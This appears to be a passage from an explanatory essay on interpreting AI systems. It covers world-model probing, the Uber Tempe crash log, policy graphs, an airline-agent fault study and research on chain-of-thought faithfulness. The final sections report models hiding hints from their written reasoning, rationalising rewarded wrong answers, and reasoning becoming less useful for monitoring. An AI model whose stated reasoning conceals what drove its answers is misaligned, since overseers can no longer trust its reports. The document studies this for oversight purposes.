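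Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the network's outputs and found many streets that do not exist. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one, either a random turn or the one the network had ranked lowest. A driver with a good map would find a new route, but the networks did worse as detours became more frequent. Another test compared two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network that represents only where the taxi is should accept the same continuations after both routes, but the tested network often did not. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was far from recovering the true map.

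Input scores would not have helped anyone reach this conclusion. They might show that the destination and the latest turns mattered most, but those inputs should matter most to a driver with either an accurate map or a badly wrong one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. By comparing the activity on new rides with the results, they correctly identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

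To check that the network used this information, they drove the taxi to an intersection one move from its destination, then edited the network's internal state to represent the taxi at another intersection, where a different move was needed. In 200 such tests, the network chose the move for the false location 93.0% of the time. It did so 8.0% of the time when the edit used the patterns of random intersections, and never without an edit.

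The network had also learned how streets connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues activated the pattern for one intersection and specified a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection increased the most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five largest increases in 93.3%. A separate pattern, which they call a goal compass, gave the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

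If the map is good, something else must cause the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of them to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the true position can become so weak that another intersection's pattern dominates. This happened mainly on long rides when the destination was still far away. Such situations were very rare in training, but the detours made them common. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the network chose a turn while its internal state placed the taxi at the wrong intersection, and removing the mistaken pattern cut the probability of an illegal move by 55%.

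This is a clear case of a system acting on a false estimate of its surroundings. The turn may be legal at the network's estimate of the taxi's location but impossible at the real one. A score for each past turn could not reveal the mistake, because the estimated location is not part of the input.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the route comparison test. In every pair, the internal state at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, when the continuations made the rides long and difficult.

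The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network's directions do not add up to a coherent map, which still matters to anyone who relies on those directions. The network may nevertheless have a coherent map inside, as Beckmann and colleagues showed. But its difficulty in tracking its position does not explain every failure. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of detour rides that reached the destination rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

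Their defence also applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections, and in the one trained on noisy routes, at 17.1%. Those two networks almost never handled the detours, and the original verdict seems right for them.

### Orbits and other unfamiliar tasks

A network may represent its world well enough for the task it was trained on and still have missed the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this without examining the network's internal activity. They give a trained model a small amount of information about a new task and see how it fills in the rest. Any pattern in how it generalises, which they call its inductive bias, is evidence of what it has learned.

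Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict orbits. A model could do this well using only regularities like Kepler's, which describe how planets move, without learning Newton's explanation that the movement comes from a force that depends on mass and distance. They therefore tested whether the model would generalise towards Newton's forces when it had to predict force vectors. They report that their models' biases were generally not towards the known laws, so they examined what the models had learned instead. In Othello, for example, the models tended to group boards by which next moves were legal, even though different boards can have the same legal moves.

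Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in their taxi network. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, but the network could still tell them apart. They argue that the grouping helps, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. So a network can group states by legal moves and still represent more about them. The question about orbits remains open, because a network can represent the position of every planet correctly without representing the force between them.

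An internal edit shows that a representation affects the task the network already performs, while the inductive bias test measures whether the network will rely on the same structure in a new task. Vafa and colleagues report that models that did better on their test also did better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying world. A robot could pass an editing test for locked doors and fail the inductive bias test if it used its knowledge of locks to choose a route but not to predict which rooms would be empty.

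### Unspoken words in language models

For Othello and the taxi rides, a program can supply labels from a complete list of possible states, but no such list exists for the situations a general language model handles. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for words that a model is ready to use but has not written. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

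Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a relative of the gradient methods for input features. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the internal activity h would affect the activity at the final layer, now and at later words, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the current activity by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's own last step then turns this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity tends to make the model say across many contexts. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text.

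In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Feature scores for the prompt would probably mark "legs" and "webs" whether the model had identified the animal or only memorised a link between webs and the number eight.

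They repeated the test with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concepts produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. One objection is that the pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8". To check this, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number.

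The lens also showed plans for words the model had not yet written. When the model had to write a second line to follow "The soldier marched into the night", the word "fight" appeared in the lens before the model began the line, which then ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Some readings concerned the model's circumstances. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) singles out a case in which the model received fabricated search results. The lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which did not necessarily appear in the answer. This comes close to showing what the system takes its situation to be, but single words leave much unspecified. "Fake" might refer to the search results,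 the website or the whole conversation, and a person has to decide which, as the students did when they described pale patches of a photograph as snow.

A word that appears in the lens may also have no influence on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time and hardly affected the continuations.

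When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number for their length appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long the lines were, the number did appear, and changing it changed the answer. The model evidently had some measure of line length in both tasks, so finding nothing in the lens does not show that the model lacks the information.

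Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as incomplete and approximate. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and the patterns it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. A broader test examined whether one pattern could serve several questions, such as a country's capital and its language. Only 76 of 192 exchanges produced the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. In the volume of commentary, Neel Nanda, who led the study of "mine" and "yours", replicates some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

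A language model's own account of what it takes to be happening may not be reliable. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same group on how a model adds numbers, in which the model's description of its method had little to do with how it had reached the result. Even a correct reading of the internal state does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Beckmann and colleagues cite Lepori and colleagues, who found in 2026 that language models can build a representation from text in their context and then fail to use it when needed.

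### Looking for the right fact

Every probe starts from a researcher's idea of what a network might represent. Li and colleagues looked for black and white pieces because people see an Othello board that way, and they reached a mistaken conclusion about how the network stored the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their example is a unit whose activity tracks the square of the distance between two objects. The square is convenient for computing gravity, which depends on it, even though it looks like an awkward way to represent distance.

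The wrong guess had a limited effect here because the nonlinear probe still recovered the board. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network barely represented it. A failed probe can mean that the information is absent, that it is stored in a form the probe cannot detect, or that the network represents its environment using different categories from the researcher's.

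The engineer who trained a probe for locks would not learn whether the robot had registered a wet floor on the other side of the door unless she thought to collect examples of wet floors and train another probe. The Jacobian lens searches for a whole vocabulary instead of one chosen fact, but it replaces the researcher's categories with those of written language. A robot may represent the feel of a sticking hinge, for which its vocabulary has no word.

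## Records of what systems did and what they took the situation to be

Some systems store their estimate of their surroundings under labels that engineers chose, so an investigator can read it from a log instead of training a probe. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the log showed how its software had classified her at each moment.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo driven by Uber's software, with a human operator behind the wheel, hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the accident. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds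 before the crash from data that Uber supplied.

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and the typical goal of that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

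Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. This is how it classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
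| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software tracked Herzberg until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. Right after a change, it usually treated her as stationary, and when a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last second and a half, neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the car kept going at about 44 miles per hour.

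At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. After that second, the strongest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

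A correct prediction would have helped even 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then nearly 50 metres away. Braking within the software's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres, not counting any lag in the brakes. The one-second delay would not have applied, because the software counted a situation as an emergency only if it required harder braking than those limits allowed.

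This part of the NTSB's explanation describes how the software classified the object in front of the car and where it predicted the object would go. It contains no feature weights. If an engineer had scored how much each sensor reading 2.5 seconds before the impact contributed to the decision to keep going, the readings from Herzberg and her bicycle might have scored close to zero. But those scores could be low whether the software had classified her as a bicycle that would stay in its lane, classified her as a stationary object, or failed to detect her, and each of those faults needs a different repair.

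Scores for the path prediction would have been more useful. Just after a reclassification, Herzberg's earlier positions would have scored zero because the software no longer used them, which would have pointed to the faulty rule. The timeline does not show why the software classified the lidar data as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another, and scores might also help explain that. But somebody would still have to read the log to learn that the software expected her to stay in the next lane.

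The predictions count as the system's expectations under the working definition because the software stored them and used them to guide the car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

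NTSB investigators found that the car's recorded motion matched data from the Volvo's own control modules. They relied on Uber's data for the classifications, which that check did not cover. The log was also easy to read because engineers had divided the software into steps with named results. A single network trained to turn camera images into steering commands might have no entry for "bicycle", and investigators would need probes and edits like those Beckmann and colleagues used on the taxi network.

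The software's mistakes explain only part of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, assuming ideal sensors, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. Investigators had to look at the company as well as the car to explain why one distracted person was the last safeguard.

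### Estimating where an agent is heading

Outsiders often have no access to a system's software, but they may have a record of what the system did. A policy graph summarizes such a record by showing how an agent moves from one situation to another. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work by Hayes and Shah to estimate which situations an agent is heading for. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to self-driving cars.

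To build a graph, someone first chooses a short list of statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is at a door" and "the door is open". Each combination of true and false values is a state, so every moment in the log falls into one of a limited number of states. Counting then gives P(s), the share of time the agent spends in state s, and P(s′, a | s), the probability that an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′.

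Next, the observer proposes something the agent may be trying to do. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this a desire, and define it as a set of states together with an action to take there. For the delivery robot, the states could be those in which it is at an open door, and the action could be to move forward. The intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that the agent will reach one of those states and take the action:

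I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum runs over every path from s to one of the desired states, leaving out paths that fulfil the desire along the way.

Suppose the log shows what happens in each minute that the robot spends at a closed door. The door opens 30% of the time, the robot goes on waiting 60% of the time, and it turns away 10% of the time. The probability that the door opens before the robot gives up is

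0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6² × 0.3 + … = 0.75

If the robot goes through an open door 90% of the time, its intention to go through is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A robot that waits until an operator sends a new route never moves forward when the door opens, so its intention is 0. A policy graph can therefore distinguish the two robots that had identical feature scores on arrival, because it includes what each does afterwards.

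The user also sets a commitment threshold, and the method attributes an intention to the agent only when the probability reaches it. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more likely to be fulfilled but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), by the same group, calls such accounts telic explanations because they explain an action by the situation it helps to bring about.

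Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. They proposed three desires: to start a new pot, to add an onion to a pot already started, and to deliver soup. In a kitchen that kept the two cooks apart, one agent never delivered soup but often started pots and added onions. This may have been sensible, because specialising in cooking or delivery works well in that kitchen. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the three desires, so the graph could not explain its behaviour. The method can thus show that a guess about what an agent is doing is wrong, which is an improvement on relying on impressions from a few minutes of play.

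An agent can be very likely to reach a situation without pursuing it. A graph built from the CoinRun training levels would show a successful agent as having a strong intention to touch the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that their agents ran past the coin when it was in a new place.

The graph also describes the world in the observer's terms. It estimates how the environment responds to each action from what actually happened, which may differ from what the agent expects. Suppose one robot takes some doors to be locked and others to be in use, but the graph has no statement about locks. The graph would then mix the two kinds of waiting and give an intermediate probability that is wrong for both. A graph of the Uber car's positions and speeds might have shown that it usually avoided objects in its way, but not that it expected Herzberg to stay in the next lane.

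### Airline agents that lost track

Agents built on language models leave fuller records, because they act by writing messages and calling tools, such as a program that searches for flights. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares what feature scores and these records reveal.

They began with a task that suits feature scores, deciding whether a job advert was for a post in information technology. They altered the input slightly and used rank correlation to measure how well the features kept their order of importance. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.86 for a logistic regression based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a neural network. Stable scores need not be faithful, since a method that always ranked words alphabetically would be perfectly stable but give no information about the model.

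The second part of the study used 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, a test in which an agent has to search for, change or cancel bookings. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, read the record of each run and marked which of six faults the agent had committed. GPT-5 did not receive the outcome of the run.

One of the faults was inconsistent tracking of the situation, as when an agent changes a customer's flight and later treats the old booking as still valid. The table shows how often GPT-5 marked each fault.

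| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tracking of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions that did not fit the request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Failure to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |

The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where it lost track of the situation and 73.5% of the others. No other fault separated failed runs from successful ones as clearly. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, and Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were mostly minor errors from which the agent recovered.

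This result is about whether an agent's picture of its situation still matches the facts, which feature scores leave out. But the study is small. If losing track had no connection with failure, a result at least this unlikely would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With six faults to compare, the chance of at least one such result would be about 15% if the faults were independent. A difficult request could also make an agent both lose track and fail, without one causing the other. *From Features to Actions* states in its abstract that the fault reduces the probability of success by 49%, but acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that the evidence is mainly correlational.

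A further experiment on web searches adds little because the agent completed only 2 of 33 tasks. GPT-5 marked a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this fault as a decisive mistake. But both successes would be free of it by chance about 29% of the time.

To compare the records with feature scores, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six fault labels. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from the labels and applied SHAP to that model. Actions that did not fit the request had the largest average score (0.47), followed by inconsistent tracking and incorrect use of a tool (both about 0.42). They conclude that feature attribution can summarise which faults matter across many runs but cannot reliably locate what went wrong in a single run.

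SHAP explained the stand-in model and not the agent, so the experiment hardly tests the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The six labels left out the order of events, so no method applied to them could have found the step where a run went wrong. A fairer test would score the earlier messages and tool results for their effect on one of the agent's own actions, such as a mistaken cancellation. A high score for an outdated message could be a good clue to where the agent lost track.

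The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 had no access to the agent's internal activity, so it inferred from the visible record that the agent had lost track. A reader of the record may notice, even without the official outcome, that the agent has booked the wrong flight, and then look harder for faults in that run. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge introduces subjectivity.

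The study's counts also disagree. The percentages for the six faults imply 31 successful runs and 19 failed ones, with inconsistent tracking in 6 of the successes and 10 of the failures, but the study's summary gives 28 successes and 22 failures. If the only error is that three failed runs were counted as successes, inconsistent tracking would have occurred in 45% to 59% of failures and 11% to 21% of successes. It would still be more common in failures, but if the true figures were 45% and 21%, a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

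Chaduvula and colleagues recommend that an explanation of an agent come with evidence from the run and checks on its reliability. They want the agent's stated intentions shown beside its actions and the results its tools returned, so a reader can see where they differ.

### What an agent writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can include statements that no feature score can express, such as "the customer has already cancelled the return flight, so I only need to change the outward one". If such statements reliably matched what the agent took to be true and what it expected, they would supply much of the information that feature scores leave out.

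In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering is faithful. Its researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or the answer hidden in what looked like technical data about the question. When a model had used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

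Some hints were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude's reasoning mentioned these hints in 41% of cases and R1's in 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which omitted the hint, were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The hint is a feature of the input, and the researchers knew it had mattered because they compared the model's answers with and without it. This simple perturbation revealed an influence that most of the written explanations left out. Feature scores are therefore still useful to an auditor who has the model's reasoning.

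Anthropic also tested whether training would make Claude mention hints more often in its reasoning. Its researchers trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, which should require reasoning. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

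Anthropic points out that these tests were contrived and used multiple-choice questions easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. This matters for agents, whose tasks may be too long to complete without written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

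Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over many units, so any short text about it must leave most of it out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, many passed, and for some models more than half did. They also found that models mention hints far more often when given a larger budget for producing answers. Zaman and Srivastava note that mentioning the hint does not prove much either, because a model may bring it up only when checking an answer it reached another way.

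The distinction is reasonable, but the omissions can still do harm. The bank told the applicant nothing false, yet it misled her about what decided the outcome by leaving her address out of its explanation.

Models' stated reasoning can also omit or misstate the reasons for their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between answers to paired questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran counterfactual experiments on prompts from real conversations, using the small model Qwen3-8B. It found some reasoning that gave a wrong cause, and some that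 gave no wrong cause but omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate as a language model that read the complete chain of thought, and afterwards they were more accurate. So at least some of the information about the hint's influence is present in the network's activity from the start, whether or not it appears in the text.

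Researchers are still trying to improve faithfulness through training. *CRoS* (2026) proposes a training reward and reports that it makes models more accurate and more faithful. Its test uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, adds a hint towards a wrong answer, and counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint when the answer changes. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. More capable models do not necessarily have more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

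Most of this research tests whether a model's reasoning mentions a particular influence on its answer, and in that respect treats the reasoning as another feature-based explanation. An agent's statements about its situation need a different test, because a statement such as "the customer has cancelled the return flight" describes the environment, not an influence. Comparing the statement with the airline's records shows whether it is true, but finding out whether the agent relied on it is harder.

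One way is to change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In the airline example, an engineer could rewrite the sentence to say that the return flight is still booked, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and let the agent continue. If the agent now tries to change both flights, its behaviour depends on what the sentence says. If it still changes only one, it may be relying on the original tool result, which remains in its context, or on something it never wrote down.
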